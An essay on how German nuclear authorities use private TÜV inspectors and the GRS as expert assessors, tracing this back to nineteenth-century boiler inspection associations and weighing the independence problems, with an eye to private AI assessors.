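# TÜV and GRS as expert bodies in German nuclear licensing, and what they show about private AI assessors

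## How Germany licenses nuclear plants and who advises the authorities

In Germany, the ministries of the sixteen federal states (Länder) license and supervise nuclear plants. They leave much of the technical checking to private inspection companies called TÜVs (Technische Überwachungsvereine, or technical inspection associations). A TÜV examines the safety documents of the operator, the company that applies for or holds the licence. It repeats calculations, inspects the plant and gives the ministry a written opinion. The ministry picks the TÜV, and the operator ultimately pays for the work. This arrangement has lasted through the construction of Germany's reactors, decades of political conflict over nuclear power and the closure of every power reactor in the country.

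People living near German reactors had good reason to ask why anyone would trust a private company paid with the operator's money. The same question now arises about private firms that assess AI systems. Germany has a long record of trying to answer it, including some bad quarrels.

### Federation and states

The Atomic Energy Act (Atomgesetz) dates from December 1959, after West Germany had formally renounced nuclear weapons. Only the federation can legislate on nuclear energy, under Article 73 of the Basic Law, the German constitution. The states execute the Act "on federal commission" under Articles 85 and 87c, and the federal environment ministry (BMUKN, called BMUV until 2025) oversees them. BMUV's *Constitution and laws* sets out this division of powers.

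In practice, a state ministry grants the licence, inspects the plant and issues any orders to the operator. The federal ministry checks whether the state is acting lawfully and sensibly. If the two cannot agree, the federal ministry can take over the decision on the substance and send the state a binding instruction. The state must then issue that decision in its own name. In BMUKN's *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2025), an account of nuclear safety for an international review, the government calls this a last resort and says talks usually settle the matter.

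Only the states may deal formally with plant operators. It is less clear who may deal with them informally. *Kernkraftwerk Biblis A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court*, a commentary on the court's 2002 ruling, concludes that the judges indirectly allowed the federal government to use informal measures towards third parties, as long as these were not binding.

Licensing is also supposed to be separate from the promotion of industry. The German government's *Advance Reference Material IRRS Mission 2019*, prepared for reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency, affirms an "effective separation" of the two tasks in both the states and the federation. Yet its list of licensing and supervisory authorities includes North Rhine-Westphalia's ministry of economic affairs, so that state, at least, had to separate the two tasks within a single ministry.

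### What a section 7 licence requires

Section 7 of the Act requires a licence to build, operate, substantially modify or dismantle a nuclear plant. The applicant and the responsible managers must be reliable and qualified, and the other staff must know how to run the plant safely. There must be money to cover liability for damage, the plant must be protected against sabotage, and the site must not conflict with overriding public interests. Finally, the applicant must have taken the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the state of science and technology, and most of the experts' work concerns this condition.

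In the procedure the European Nuclear Society describes, the operator applies in writing to the ministry of the state where the plant will stand. The application includes a safety report, which must allow outsiders to judge whether the plant could affect their rights. The ministry announces the project and displays the papers publicly for two months. People can object in writing during this period, and the ministry later discusses the objections with them and the applicant at a hearing. Independent experts help the ministry examine the application, while the federal ministry may ask for documents and obtain further opinions. The state ministry then decides, and people affected by the decision can challenge it in the administrative courts. For large plants, the authorities issued partial licences for successive stages.

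A modification counts as substantial, even if it makes the plant safer, unless any effect on safety would obviously be insignificant. Raising a reactor's thermal output is the standard example. For smaller changes, operators only have to notify the supervising ministry, which may send inspectors to watch the work.

Supervision continues for the life of the plant. The ministry can order the operator to stop work or take protective measures, and it must revoke the licence if the plant poses a considerable hazard that nobody can remove within a reasonable time. While reactors were running, officials visited each plant about once a week on average, according to BMUKN. The authorised experts, whom the ministry consults under section 20 of the Act, came more often.

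### The Kalkar decision of 1978

The Federal Constitutional Court interpreted the key phrase "state of science and technology" in a case about the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. (A breeder produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, in this case plutonium.) The authorities had granted a first partial licence in December 1972, and a man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued to have it revoked. He lost in the first court, but the appeal court thought that a technology with such grave implications needed more concrete criteria from parliament than the Act contained. It referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

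The judges answered in August 1978, in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), that section 7 was precise enough. Parliament itself had to decide whether Germany would use nuclear energy, and it had done so by passing the Act. It did not also have to write the technical requirements. The judges compared three standards that a statute can set:

- *Generally recognised technical rules.* An authority or court need only find out what most practising engineers think. The drawback is that such rules lag behind new technology.
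- *The state of the art.* A technique can count before it has won general recognition or proved itself in practice. The standard is more current, but authorities and courts have a harder time establishing the facts.
- *The state of science and technology.* This is the standard in section 7, and the strictest. Precautions must follow the latest scientific findings, whether or not engineers can yet put them into practice.

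Under the third standard, the ministry must refuse the licence if a precaution is scientifically necessary but nobody can yet build it. The judges preferred this open wording to fixed limits because rigid rules would hold back both technical development and safety. They called it a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights".

The Act requires the best possible precaution against dangers and risks, but the judges did not demand absolute safety. The acceptable probability of an accident falls as its possible consequences get worse. An authority may grant a licence only if, by the state of science and technology, it can practically rule out harm to life, health and property. Some uncertainty will remain beyond that point because human knowledge has limits. The judges called this the residual risk and held that all citizens have to bear it as a "socially acceptable burden".

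The judges left it to the executive to decide where practical certainty begins, because they thought it better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures as knowledge changed. For a power reactor, this task falls first to a state ministry, which must keep up with research in fields from metallurgy to seismology. Few ministries could do that alone. BMUKN estimates that licensing and supervising one plant takes 30 to 40 people a year, including the outside experts. It says state officials need "above all, broad, generalist knowledge", enough to check that the experts have covered everything and to reach a decision where their statements differ. An expert's opinion does not bind the ministry, but an official who wants to overrule a specialist on a question such as how a steel pipe fractures will probably want another specialist's opinion first.

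### Who advises whom

The TÜVs advise the states. TÜV SÜD, TÜV Nord and TÜV Rheinland do most of the work, usually under framework agreements that oblige them to keep qualified staff and knowledge available for years ahead. Their engineers are on site so often that BMUKN describes the TÜV as "almost permanently present" in the plant. At Mülheim-Kärlich in Rhineland-Palatinate, for example, TÜV Rheinland acted as the state's authorised expert during construction, operation and dismantling.

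The federal government's main expert body is the Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a non-profit company in which the TÜVs hold a large share. GRS carries out safety research and studies incidents at German and foreign plants. When an incident could recur elsewhere in Germany, GRS circulates a notice with recommendations. It has 355 employees and had revenue of €47.1 million in 2025, according to its *Profil 2026* (2026). Most of that revenue is public money.

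The Reactor Safety Commission (RSK), a committee rather than a company, also advises the federal ministry. The ministry appoints its members, who come mainly from universities, research institutes, expert organisations and industry. They serve unpaid and take no instructions. The commission publishes its recommendations once the ministry has approved publication, and each state then works out how they apply to its own plants.

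The Öko-Institut is an environmental research institute that grew out of the movement against nuclear power in the 1970s. Its early specialists were counter-experts who examined a plant's safety case on behalf of its critics. Today the federal ministry lists it among its regular expert organisations, and state authorities hire it for special questions.

The ministry commissions the expert, sets the scope of the work and pays the bill, then reclaims the cost from the operator. The government says this prevents the operator from influencing the result. The experts' contracts require them to be impartial, and they run their own checks and calculations, preferably with different methods and computer codes from the applicant's.

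That deals fairly well with the danger that an operator will shop around for a friendly assessor, but much less well with other dangers. A TÜV that depends on a state ministry for steady work has a reason to please the ministry, and German state governments have held strong views both for and against nuclear power. The companies also have other customers. TÜV Rheinland, for example, offers its nuclear services to operators and suppliers as well as to authorities. Long familiarity with a plant gives a TÜV detailed knowledge of it, but an engineer who has passed the same component for twenty years might find it hard to see it afresh. Neighbours of the plant cannot check the calculations themselves, and the formal safeguards give them no way to know whether the engineers got them right.

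### After the last shutdown

Germany no longer operates any power reactors. In 2011 parliament immediately ended the authorisation of eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last of them at the end of 2022. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's attack on Ukraine, parliament let Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 run until 15 April 2023 with the fuel they already had. The federal ministry first asked the RSK whether this was safe. The commission saw no safety reason against it and made five organisational recommendations. The last full ten-yearly safety reviews of the three plants dated from 2009, because the law let operators skip the next one if closure was near. BMUKN said that a few extra months left no time for a new review and that continuous supervision had kept the plants safe.

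All three closed on the appointed day. The Act now bars new licences for power reactors, and section 7 matters mainly for dismantling.

By June 2025, 33 German reactors were under decommissioning, including experimental and demonstration plants, and only three had completed the process. Operators of closed power plants must start dismantling without delay, but the licensing procedure alone takes four to six years on average. TÜV NORD's *The long road to the green field* explains that the company's experts check the licence applications for the authority. Once the licence is granted, the supervising ministry and its experts must also be involved in every significant step of the work.

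The hazard drops sharply once the fuel has left the plant, but mistakes still happen. BMUKN reports that workers at closed plants have started sawing into a pipe not cleared for dismantling, cut through a pipeline still in use and thrown away a drain funnel meant to stay. Poor marking of disused parts contributed to these mistakes. Similar errors could disable a safety system the plant still needs, so GRS sent a notice to other German plants and a report to the International Atomic Energy Agency's incident database.

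The experts also work on spent fuel. Most of it sits in storage halls at the old plant sites or in a few central facilities, under licences that generally run for 40 years. The federal waste-safety office, BASE, grants those licences, and in 2019 the German government named the TÜVs among the experts BASE commissions for this work. Germany has not yet chosen a site for a final repository for the most radioactive waste, and the government has conceded that it will miss the legal target of doing so by 2031.

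Six research reactors were still running in May 2025. Four are training reactors at universities, with outputs of two watts or less. The largest, at Garching near Munich, reaches 20 megawatts. State ministries license and supervise the reactors under the rules for power plants, which they adapt according to the risk.

Many experienced officials at the ministries have retired or soon will, and BMUKN admits that posts can often be filled only by people with no nuclear background. It expects a newcomer's full training to take three years. In the meantime, the ministries are likely to rely more on their outside experts.

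Those experts have been looking for work beyond Germany's fission reactors. The federal government still pays for research on the safety of foreign reactors, since an accident across the border could reach Germany. TÜV NORD's *Decommissioning, dismantling and clearance of nuclear facilities* advertises more than 60 years of nuclear expertise to clients at home and abroad. GRS's *Profil 2025* (2025) lists nuclear fusion and the safety aspects of artificial intelligence among its fields of work.

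## The boiler inspection associations, 1866 to 1914

The TÜVs began as clubs of factory owners who wanted to stop their steam boilers from exploding. A boiler holds water and steam under high pressure, and if its shell fails, the steam can wreck the building. In the mid-nineteenth century, many firms left their boilers to untrained workers, sometimes children, who had other jobs to do during a twelve-hour shift. TÜV SÜD (2015), in a book for its 150th anniversary, adds that there were no common standards for metal, workmanship or maintenance.

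### The Mannheim explosion

On 28 January 1865 a boiler blew up at a brewery in the centre of Mannheim, the largest industrial town in the Grand Duchy of Baden. The blast went through the metre-thick wall of the storehouse next door. It killed one man, the brewmaster according to TÜV SÜD and the boiler attendant according to a local history, Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*. Both accounts attribute the explosion to low water and excessive pressure. The local history traces the low water to a crack in the shell, which an inspector could have found in time, but Baden had no boiler inspectors.

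On 6 January 1866, 22 Baden entrepreneurs founded a company "for the supervision and insurance of steam boilers". They copied the first such association, which boiler owners in Manchester had set up in 1855 to offer members both inspection and insurance. The first chairman, the manufacturer Carl Selbach, investigated the brewery accident and inspected the first members' boilers himself.

Few other owners were interested. Membership grew only in 1868, when Baden's trade ministry called on all boiler operators to join. The association could then afford an engineer, the 29-year-old Carl Isambert, who started work that October and set off on a tour of the grand duchy within days. He found design faults, wedged safety valves, and owners who did not know how to run their boilers safely or cheaply. He explained what to change, and on his second tour he had far fewer complaints. A year later he told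 the members that some owners waited for him "like a sick person awaits a doctor", and that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

Hamburg's boiler operators and shipping companies founded Germany's second boiler inspection association in June 1869, according to TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine*. The following year, 43 boiler owners founded one in Bavaria, according to the Bayerisches Wirtschaftsarchiv's *Am Anfang war der Dampf*. Manufacturers in Elberfeld and Barmen, in the Prussian Rhineland, founded another at a meeting in October 1872. TÜV Rheinland dates its history from that meeting in *Mit Sicherheit Zukunft gestalten* (2022). Within ten years Germany had about twenty associations.

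### Prussia starts with state officials

Prussia, by far the largest German state, had regulated boilers for decades by then. A royal order of 1831 dealt with the installation and use of steam engines, and from that year boilers needed official approval. *Die Entwicklung der Gewerbeaufsicht in Deutschland* (Poerschke, 1911), a history of German factory inspection, explains that the order was meant for boilers but mentioned only engines because nobody yet used steam for anything else.

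More rules on approval and safe operation followed over the next twenty years. But a boiler that was sound when installed could deteriorate afterwards, so a law of 7 May 1856 introduced recurring inspections. Owners had to let the inspectors in and pay them a fee. A regulation of 23 August gave the work to the royal district building officials.

The officials carried out only external inspections. They checked that the safety devices worked, which they could do while the boiler was running. The 1856 law did not provide for internal inspections, in which the owner shuts the boiler down and the inspector climbs inside to look for damage. Poerschke thought this omission was why the Prussian system gave only a modest degree of safety. A Prussian official might easily have missed the crack in the Mannheim boiler.

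TÜV SÜD is harsher about the officials, calling them overwhelmed and short of technical knowledge. That may be fair, since they were building officials, but the company descends from the associations that took over this kind of work. Poerschke's explanation also fits the fact that owners in some places formed associations early on to supplement the state's external checks with internal ones.

From the early 1870s, members of an approved association were exempt from the state's regular inspections. Around 1900 the German states also transferred inspection tasks of their own to the associations' engineers. According to the Mannheim history, the states wanted to save money and companies wanted to keep officials out of their factories. The German term for such work is *staatsentlastend* ("relieving the state"). Ina vom Feld used the noun, *Staatsentlastung*, in the title of her history of Prussian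 boiler law from 1831 to 1914, which the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory lists in *Recht in der Industriellen Revolution*.

### The terms of the exemption

Oldenburg, a small state in north-western Germany, published detailed terms in August 1894 in its *Bekanntmachung des Staatsministeriums, betreffend die Genehmigung und Untersuchung von Dampfkesseln*. State trade inspectors normally examined boilers, but the ministry could exempt the members of an owners' association that had its boilers "regularly and carefully" supervised. The association's engineers then carried out the official tests, within the powers the ministry gave them.

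The ministry could withdraw the association's privilege or an engineer's authorisation at any time. Each year the association had to send the ministry a list of members and their boilers, a summary of all tests and their results, and a general report. It also had to notify the trade inspectors immediately whenever a boiler joined or left its supervision, so an owner who resigned to escape a strict engineer would come to their attention.

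The trade inspectors examined the drawings for a boiler, and the local authority, not the association, granted or refused the permit to install it. Oldenburg thus left licensing to public authorities and let private engineers do much of the recurring technical work, as the German states later did with reactors.

The rules also set a minimum frequency for inspections. A stationary boiler needed an external inspection every two years and an internal one every six. Mobile boilers needed an external inspection every year and an internal one every three years, and ships' boilers needed them every year and every two years. The inspector also had to carry out a pressure test at least every six years, for which he filled the boiler completely with water and let out all the air. During external inspections, he checked whether the attendant could use the safety equipment.

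In exceptional cases the ministry could give the same privilege to an individual boiler owner, a private railway or a shipping line that had suitable arrangements of its own. This clause is harder to defend, because such a firm could inspect itself without oversight even from the other members of an association.

Baden reached a similar system by a different route. In January 1874, eight years after the founding of the Mannheim association, a new law required boiler owners to admit an official expert, provide the workers and equipment he needed, and pay for the inspection. An ordinance issued that March allowed owners who already belonged to an association to have its expert test a new boiler instead. It also required associations to give their experts an officially certified pressure gauge, so that the experts did not have to rely on the owner's. Schlusser's *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen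 Vorschriften im Grossherzogthum Baden* (1889) reprints both the law and the ordinance.

### Why an owner would want a strict inspector

The arrangement had an apparent conflict of interest. Boiler owners founded the associations, chaired them and paid for them through dues and inspection fees, and the engineer was their employee. In Bavaria the first chairman was Georg Krauss, a locomotive manufacturer.

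Yet an owner had a strong interest in learning about a crack before the boiler burst. An explosion could ruin his business, and TÜV SÜD admits that many entrepreneurs probably cared more about this than about the deaths. Members had another reason to welcome Isambert, because he also showed them how to save money. If one member wanted a lenient report, the others had no reason to share the blame for the next explosion. A modern company that hires its own certifier does not face such pressure from its peers.

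The owners who ran the associations bore only part of the harm from a boiler explosion, though. An explosion could destroy an owner's factory, but it could also kill his attendant and the neighbours. They would have wanted repairs that weren't worth the expense to him.

Insurance could have narrowed this gap, because an insurer that pays for explosions risks its own money when its engineer overlooks a crack. The founders in Mannheim provided for insurance in their original articles, as their English model did, but it evidently attracted few members in the first two years, whereas the ministry's appeal of 1868 attracted many. After the law of 1874, every boiler owner in Baden had to pay for an inspection, and if he joined the association, one of its engineers would do at least part of the work. By the end of 1897 the association supervised 3,338 of Baden's 3,547 boilers, or 94%, according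 to the official figures in *Die Dampfkessel im Großherzogthum Baden Ende 1897*. The state railways looked after 123 of the others and the factory inspectors 86.

Given these figures, the system is hard to describe as simple self-regulation. Some owners started it voluntarily, and a government then gave the rest a reason to join.

*Die Dampfkesselüberwachung nach dem Stande vom Jahresschluß 1904* records that by the end of 1904 the association oversaw 4,078 boilers, while the interior ministry's own mechanical expert oversaw 69. If the ministry had withdrawn recognition from the association, it would have needed other engineers for thousands of boilers, and nearly all of those with experience worked for the association. The threat of withdrawing recognition works best against a small assessor that the state can easily replace.

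### Did private inspection prevent explosions?

In his report for 1877, Walther Gyssling, chief engineer of the Bavarian boiler inspection association, told members that none of the more than 1,000 boilers under its supervision had exploded in five years. TÜV SÜD contrasts this with two explosions among state-inspected boilers in Bavaria in 1878 alone.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because TÜV SÜD does not say how many boilers the state inspected. Two explosions would be a rate of one in 1,000 among 2,000 boilers, but one in 5,000 among 10,000. The association may also have been lucky. If one boiler in 5,000 exploded in an average year, an association with 1,000 boilers would still have had a 37% chance of seeing no explosions in five years. Careful owners were also more likely to join, which would have left the state with the careless ones. The same objection applies to TÜV SÜD's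 claim that the Manchester association improved safety twentyfold.

Isambert's two tours are better evidence, because the same engineer visited many of the same boilers both times, and those boilers were older on the second tour. In Württemberg, Heinrich Bellmer reported in 1877 that in twelve months he had dealt with 172 defects that posed an immediate danger of explosion. Even if only a tenth of them were that serious, this would be a good year's work. But both men were reporting on their own success to the people who paid them, and because there were no binding standards at the time, each expert largely decided for himself what counted as a dangerous defect.

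In 1881 the national federation of inspection associations and the association of German ironworks engineers agreed rules for testing boiler materials. Rules for calculating the strength of the boiler body followed in 1884. Any later fall in explosions could be due to better boilers. Baden's boilers were modern. At the end of 1897, more than a third were under five years old and only 290 were over 25.

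But newer boilers also ran at higher pressures. In 1897, 110 boilers in Baden had permission to run at more than 10 atmospheres. By the end of 1909, 1,127 had a limit of 10 atmospheres or more, according to *Die Dampfkesselüberwachung in Baden im Jahrzehnt 1900/1909*. The later figure includes boilers limited to exactly 10 atmospheres, but including them in 1897 would raise that year's figure to at most 492. It is therefore too simple to say that boilers became safer by themselves. The associations also helped write the rules for boiler materials, so they deserve some of the credit for the better boilers.

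In 1904 the inspectors carried out 8,448 external inspections in Baden, about two per boiler, and examined 1,787 boilers internally. Between 1900 and 1909 the number of boilers rose by 17%, while the number of internal inspections nearly doubled. An association that existed only to keep the state away could have done far fewer inspections. However, these tables count inspections and do not cover explosions.

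*Quellennachweis zu Abschnitt I—XXIII und Übersicht der Veröffentlichungen* lists explosion statistics for the German Empire for every year from 1877. A fair test would compare the number of explosions per boiler under each kind of inspector, using boilers of similar age and pressure. The First World War offers a rough substitute. Many inspectors went into the army, inspections became rarer, and accidents followed. In December 1916 a boiler burst at a large power station in Nuremberg and killed three people. The comparison is weakened because the factories had also lost their trained staff, and TÜV SÜD attributes the Nuremberg accident to an operating error.

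Inspection very probably prevented explosions, but there is much less reason to think that it did so because it was private. In the early decades, the associations' specialists climbed into boilers, while the Prussian building officials they competed with looked at them from outside. The specialists would probably have found more whoever employed them. States could also hire specialists. Baden for a time used mechanical engineers from its state railway as official experts, and Oldenburg's trade inspectors carried out internal inspections in the 1890s.

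### The case for state inspectors

According to Poerschke, the argument for the Prussian law of 1856 was that written rules could not keep a boiler safe and that somebody had to keep checking it. A state inspector could check every boiler, whereas the voluntary Mannheim association grew slowly. Two years after a fatal explosion in the middle of town, most boiler owners in Baden had still not joined, and the owners who most needed an inspector were presumably the least likely to ask for one.

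Poerschke also classed boiler inspection as a branch of worker protection. On that view, entrusting it to associations of employers was odd. A state inspector did not owe his salary to the owners whose boilers he might have to shut down, even if they paid a fee for his visit.

In 1904, inspectors in Baden carried out more than 10,000 inspections and asked the authorities to intervene over defects just 11 times. Owners may have almost always made the repairs the engineer told them to make, which would be a success for Isambert's method of patient explanation. Or engineers may have hesitated to report the members who paid them. The ministry could have found out which by sending its own expert to re-inspect a random sample of the association's boilers. Annual reports like those Oldenburg required would not have been enough, because the associations wrote them.

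State inspection also had a practical weakness. The Prussian officials had other duties, and a treasury trying to save money might never have paid for enough engineers. By 1900 few governments seem to have wanted to. The Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* credits the success of the Mannheim association with ending state inspections, but the money governments saved also contributed.

### Lifts, cars and reactors

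Once the associations had engineers all over the country, governments kept giving them new work. In September 1906 Baden required anyone who put a car on the road to submit a report from an officially recognised expert, and assigned these reports to the Mannheim association. Twelve of its boiler engineers learned about cars at the carmaker Benz. The association also inspected electric lifts from 1907, at first only when the owner wanted it. In 1912 the Baden government ordered inspections every two years for passenger lifts and every four for goods lifts, and a ministerial decree made all the association's engineers official experts.

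Isambert had visited factory owners who had chosen to join his association. But by 1914 his successors were carrying out compulsory inspections for the state, and some of the people they inspected had no boiler and had never joined an association.

The Nazi government merged the 37 existing organisations into 14 regional ones in 1938, named them all TÜV and made membership compulsory for firms with equipment subject to inspection. Membership became voluntary again in West Germany after the war, but the regional monopolies lasted several more decades. In autumn 1957 the Bavarian TÜV set up a working group on nuclear energy and wrote a safety opinion on the research reactor in Munich, which started up on 31 October.

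## How an expert opinion is commissioned, paid for and used

The Bavarian TÜV wrote its opinion on the Munich research reactor in 1957, two years before the Atomic Energy Act. The Act now deals with outside experts in section 20, which is two sentences long in the federal edition, *Atomgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1959). The first sentence lets the authorities consult experts in licensing and supervision, and the second applies a few provisions from another safety statute. The rest of the relationship depends on contracts, other sections of the Act and long practice.

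### From the question to the decision

Under Section 20, a ministry "may" consult an expert, so it could in principle decide alone. In practice, according to BMUKN, the state ministries consult experts regularly and extensively, because the inspections require many scientific disciplines and special equipment. The jurist Lukes (1981) saw no legal difficulty in this. He argued that whoever takes a legal decision can rely on other people's expertise, and that in highly technical fields no single person could have all the expertise needed. He gave this as one reason why expert organisations such as the TÜVs exist.

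The ministry first decides what it wants to know, then usually turns to the TÜV with which it has a framework agreement. The agreement saves time because the ministry does not have to look for a specialist after a valve has failed. It also gives the TÜV a reason to train people for whom it would otherwise have no steady work.

The ministry always sets the scope, which gives it a good deal of influence over the answer. If it asks whether a new pump meets the plant's existing specification, the TÜV can say yes even if the specification is out of date. If it asks whether the whole cooling system meets the state of science and technology, the engineers have to examine much more.

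Once commissioned, the experts may under section 19 enter the plant at any time, carry out whatever tests their task requires and demand information from the people who work there. Only the ministry, not the experts, can give the operator orders.

The TÜV then delivers a test report, a statement or a full expert opinion. Some states have appointed technical coordinators to help officials judge it. Each coordinator knows one field well and supports colleagues with every plant in the state. The ministry is responsible for its decision whether or not it follows the expert, and German judges came to leave much of the technical assessment to the ministry.

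### From the TÜV's invoice to the operator's bill

Each state parliament sets in its budget how much the ministry can spend on its own staff and on experts. The ministry pays the TÜV's invoice and recovers the money from the operator under section 21 of the Act, which separates fees for the authority's own work from expenses such as the expert's pay. The operator has to reimburse that pay only as far as it is appropriate for the knowledge required and the difficulty of the task. An operator can therefore object to an inflated invoice, but it has no say in which expert the ministry appoints.

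An ordinance, the *Kostenverordnung zum Atomgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1981), sets the fees. In its 2016 version, the fee for a licence to build and operate a reactor was 0.2% of the construction cost, excluding land, development and preliminary planning, or €6 million for a plant costing €3 billion. Other licences under section 7, including those for modifications, cost between €500 and €1 million. Supervisory work cost between €25 and €500,000, and the ministry could charge a lump sum for repeated tasks. BMUKN gave the same ranges for modifications and supervision in 2025. The experts' pay is charged in addition to these fees.

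The state can charge up to the full fee when it refuses an application, and up to three quarters if the applicant withdraws after the ministry has started work on the substance. In both cases it can also recover its expenses, so the ministry is not left with an unpaid bill if a TÜV finds a fatal flaw. An approval can bring in more than a refusal, because the fee for a decision that favours the applicant may also reflect the decision's economic value. But the extra money goes to the state treasury, and the sums are small compared with everything else a government has at stake in a reactor.

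The federal ministry, by contrast, cannot pass the cost of its oversight on to the operators, so taxpayers pay for the opinions it orders from GRS and others. GRS is therefore further removed from the operators' money than the TÜVs are, even though the TÜVs own a large part of it. The ministry has about €65 million a year for safety research, investigations, advisory commissions and related work.

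### Replacing the pumps in an emergency cooling system

Suppose that, when German reactors were still running, an operator wanted to replace the pumps of an emergency cooling system with a new, more powerful model. These pumps keep water flowing over the fuel if a pipe breaks. Because the change could affect safety, the operator needed a licence for it.

The operator sends the ministry an application with drawings, material certificates and calculations. The calculations are meant to show that the pumps deliver enough water in the worst accident the plant has to withstand and keep working after an earthquake. The ministry commissions the TÜV to check all this and to assess whether the change affects any other safety system.

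The TÜV's engineers build their own model of the cooling system and run it with a different computer code. They calculate slightly less water than the operator did, but still enough. On a visit to the plant, they notice that a new pipe support would block access to a valve, so the operator moves it. In their written opinion, the engineers recommend approval on condition that the operator tests each pump at full flow before the reactor restarts.

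An official at the ministry reads the opinion and finds a gap. The new motors draw more current than the old ones, and in a power cut that current has to come from the emergency diesel generators. The TÜV has examined the water and the steel but has written nothing about the generators. An official can notice this without being an expert on pumps, but has to know how the parts of a plant depend on each other. BMUKN wants its officials to have this generalist knowledge. The ministry asks for a supplement, the TÜV's electrical engineers confirm that the generators have enough reserve, and the ministry grants the licence with the full-flow test as a binding condition.

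During installation, a TÜV inspector sees that one pump vibrates too much. The inspector cannot forbid the restart but has to tell the ministry at once, and the ministry can then forbid it. The operator has the shaft realigned and repeats the test.

Suppose the TÜV invoices the ministry for €80,000 and the ministry sets a fee of €20,000. The ministry pays the TÜV and bills the operator for €100,000. The operator therefore pays for every hour the TÜV spent looking for faults in its application, including its work on the diesels, although the operator is never the TÜV's client.

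If the new pumps had been so similar to the old ones that any effect on safety was obviously insignificant, the operator would only have had to notify the ministry. The experts might still have become involved, because the German government lists minor modifications among the things that the states supervise with experts' help, and the cost ordinance provides for a fee for checking them.

### The experts' duties

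Experts give up nothing by signing the impartiality clause in their contracts. The more specific duties that BMUKN describes are more useful, because somebody could notice a breach.

Nobody may give technical instructions to the people who prepare an opinion. For example, a TÜV manager who wants to keep a power company happy may not tell an engineer what to conclude about a weld. The manager still decides who gets promoted and who works on which project. But the ministry knows the names of the people preparing the opinion, so if an engineer leaves the project a month after an awkward finding, it can ask why.

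The separate calculations, preferably with a different code, guard against a bug that two teams running the same program would both reproduce. The word "preferably" allows the same code to be used, which may be unavoidable when only one good code exists. Separate calculations also don't catch errors in data that both teams share. Suppose an operator's calculations contain ten errors, four of which come from wrong data about the steel. A TÜV that recalculates everything perfectly, but takes the steel data from the operator, will find only six. To find the other four, it has to test the steel or at least question the certificates, so inspections in the workshop and on site matter as much as the calculations.

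Finally, the experts must immediately report any finding that might require official action. Without this duty, a TÜV could settle a problem quietly with the operator and mention it months later in a routine report, if at all. The duty helps most with defects that an engineer recognises as serious, and much less with a slow decline that everyone on site has got used to.

All of these duties deal with pressure from the operator or honest mistakes. They give little help to an engineer who suspects that the minister wants a particular answer.

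### Near-permanent presence and one general expert

In April 2019 an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) team spent twelve days examining German nuclear regulation at the government's invitation. It included 17 senior regulators from 16 countries, who interviewed officials and watched inspections at the Neckarwestheim plant. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Germany* (2019) notes that expert organisations' staff are often on site more frequently than German regulators. The reviewers thought this had not weakened the authorities' competence or their relationship with the operators.

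They may have been right, but they gave few reasons. The TÜV's detailed knowledge of a plant is useful, but the ministry relies on the TÜV for much of what it knows, including most of what it would need to judge the TÜV's work. Officials who visit once a week can correct for this only if they sometimes look at things the TÜV has not pointed out.

A bigger problem is that the same TÜV usually acts as general expert for the whole plant over many years. If it approved a component in 1985 and finds a design fault in it in 2005, it has to report its own earlier mistake. Using different computer codes from the operator's doesn't make the TÜV independent of its own past opinions. The obvious remedy is to ask another expert, as the state ministries do for special questions. But if a ministry does this only when it already has a doubt, it will miss the mistakes that nobody suspects.

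Replacing the general expert altogether would be hard, because a state could not quickly find people to cover the experts' share of the 30 to 40 staff needed for each plant. Baden could not easily have replaced its boiler association in 1904 either. The end of nuclear power is likely to make replacement harder. In 2019 the expert organisations working for the states told the IAEA team that they expected to cut their staff substantially, although GRS did not.

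Paying for the nuclear opinion through the ministry only partly protects a TÜV's independence if the TÜV also earns a lot from the operator for other work, such as inspecting boilers, lifts and pressure vessels outside its reactors. The operator cannot choose another nuclear assessor, but it can take its other business away. While the TÜVs had regional monopolies, this threat was probably weak for inspections that the law required, because the operator had nowhere else to go. It was stronger for voluntary services. A ministry could deal with the problem fairly easily by requiring each TÜV to disclose every year what it earned from each operator it assessed. Most people would be reassured if that income equalled 1% of the nuclear department's revenue, but not if it equalled 30%.

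### Who checks the checkers at the ministry?

An authority that buys advice has to understand it. Under the IAEA's safety standards, a regulator that takes advice keeps its responsibilities and needs enough competence of its own to make informed decisions. Regulators call an organisation that manages this an "intelligent customer". Such an organisation can write a sensible commission, understand the answer and tell when something is missing, even though it could not have done the work itself.

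The reviewers concluded in 2019 that the federal environment ministry was competent to act as an intelligent customer while keeping the final decision for itself. They also found that both the federal ministry and the states used outside experts effectively. They did not apply the phrase "intelligent customer" to the state ministries, although the states commission the TÜVs.

This praise is in some tension with the same report's finding that the federal ministry and the federal waste-safety office had few qualified engineers. Most of their specialists had studied law or natural sciences. Officials told the team that federal work was too far removed from machinery to attract engineers, and that industry paid better. The reviewers thought the shortage could affect the two bodies' "analytical culture" and suggested that the federal authorities take steps to get enough engineers.

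The states do the licensing, but the federal ministry (BMUKN) has to decide when a state has got something wrong, and for that it may have to choose between the conflicting views of a TÜV and GRS on an engineering question. BMUKN counts about 25 people with a scientific or technical background among the roughly 40 in its directorate for nuclear installations, and a physicist can follow most of a reactor safety case. The ministry had partly filled its remaining gap in engineering expertise with people from the expert organisations. They bring the right knowledge, but they may also have to assess the work of former colleagues.

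The states, by contrast, generally had enough engineers, the reviewers found, because the work there was more practical and the conditions were often more flexible than in industry. The states vary a lot, though. A smaller team returned in October 2023 and noted in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission* (2023) that the smallest authority might have only five people. An office of that size depends on outside experts for almost everything technical.

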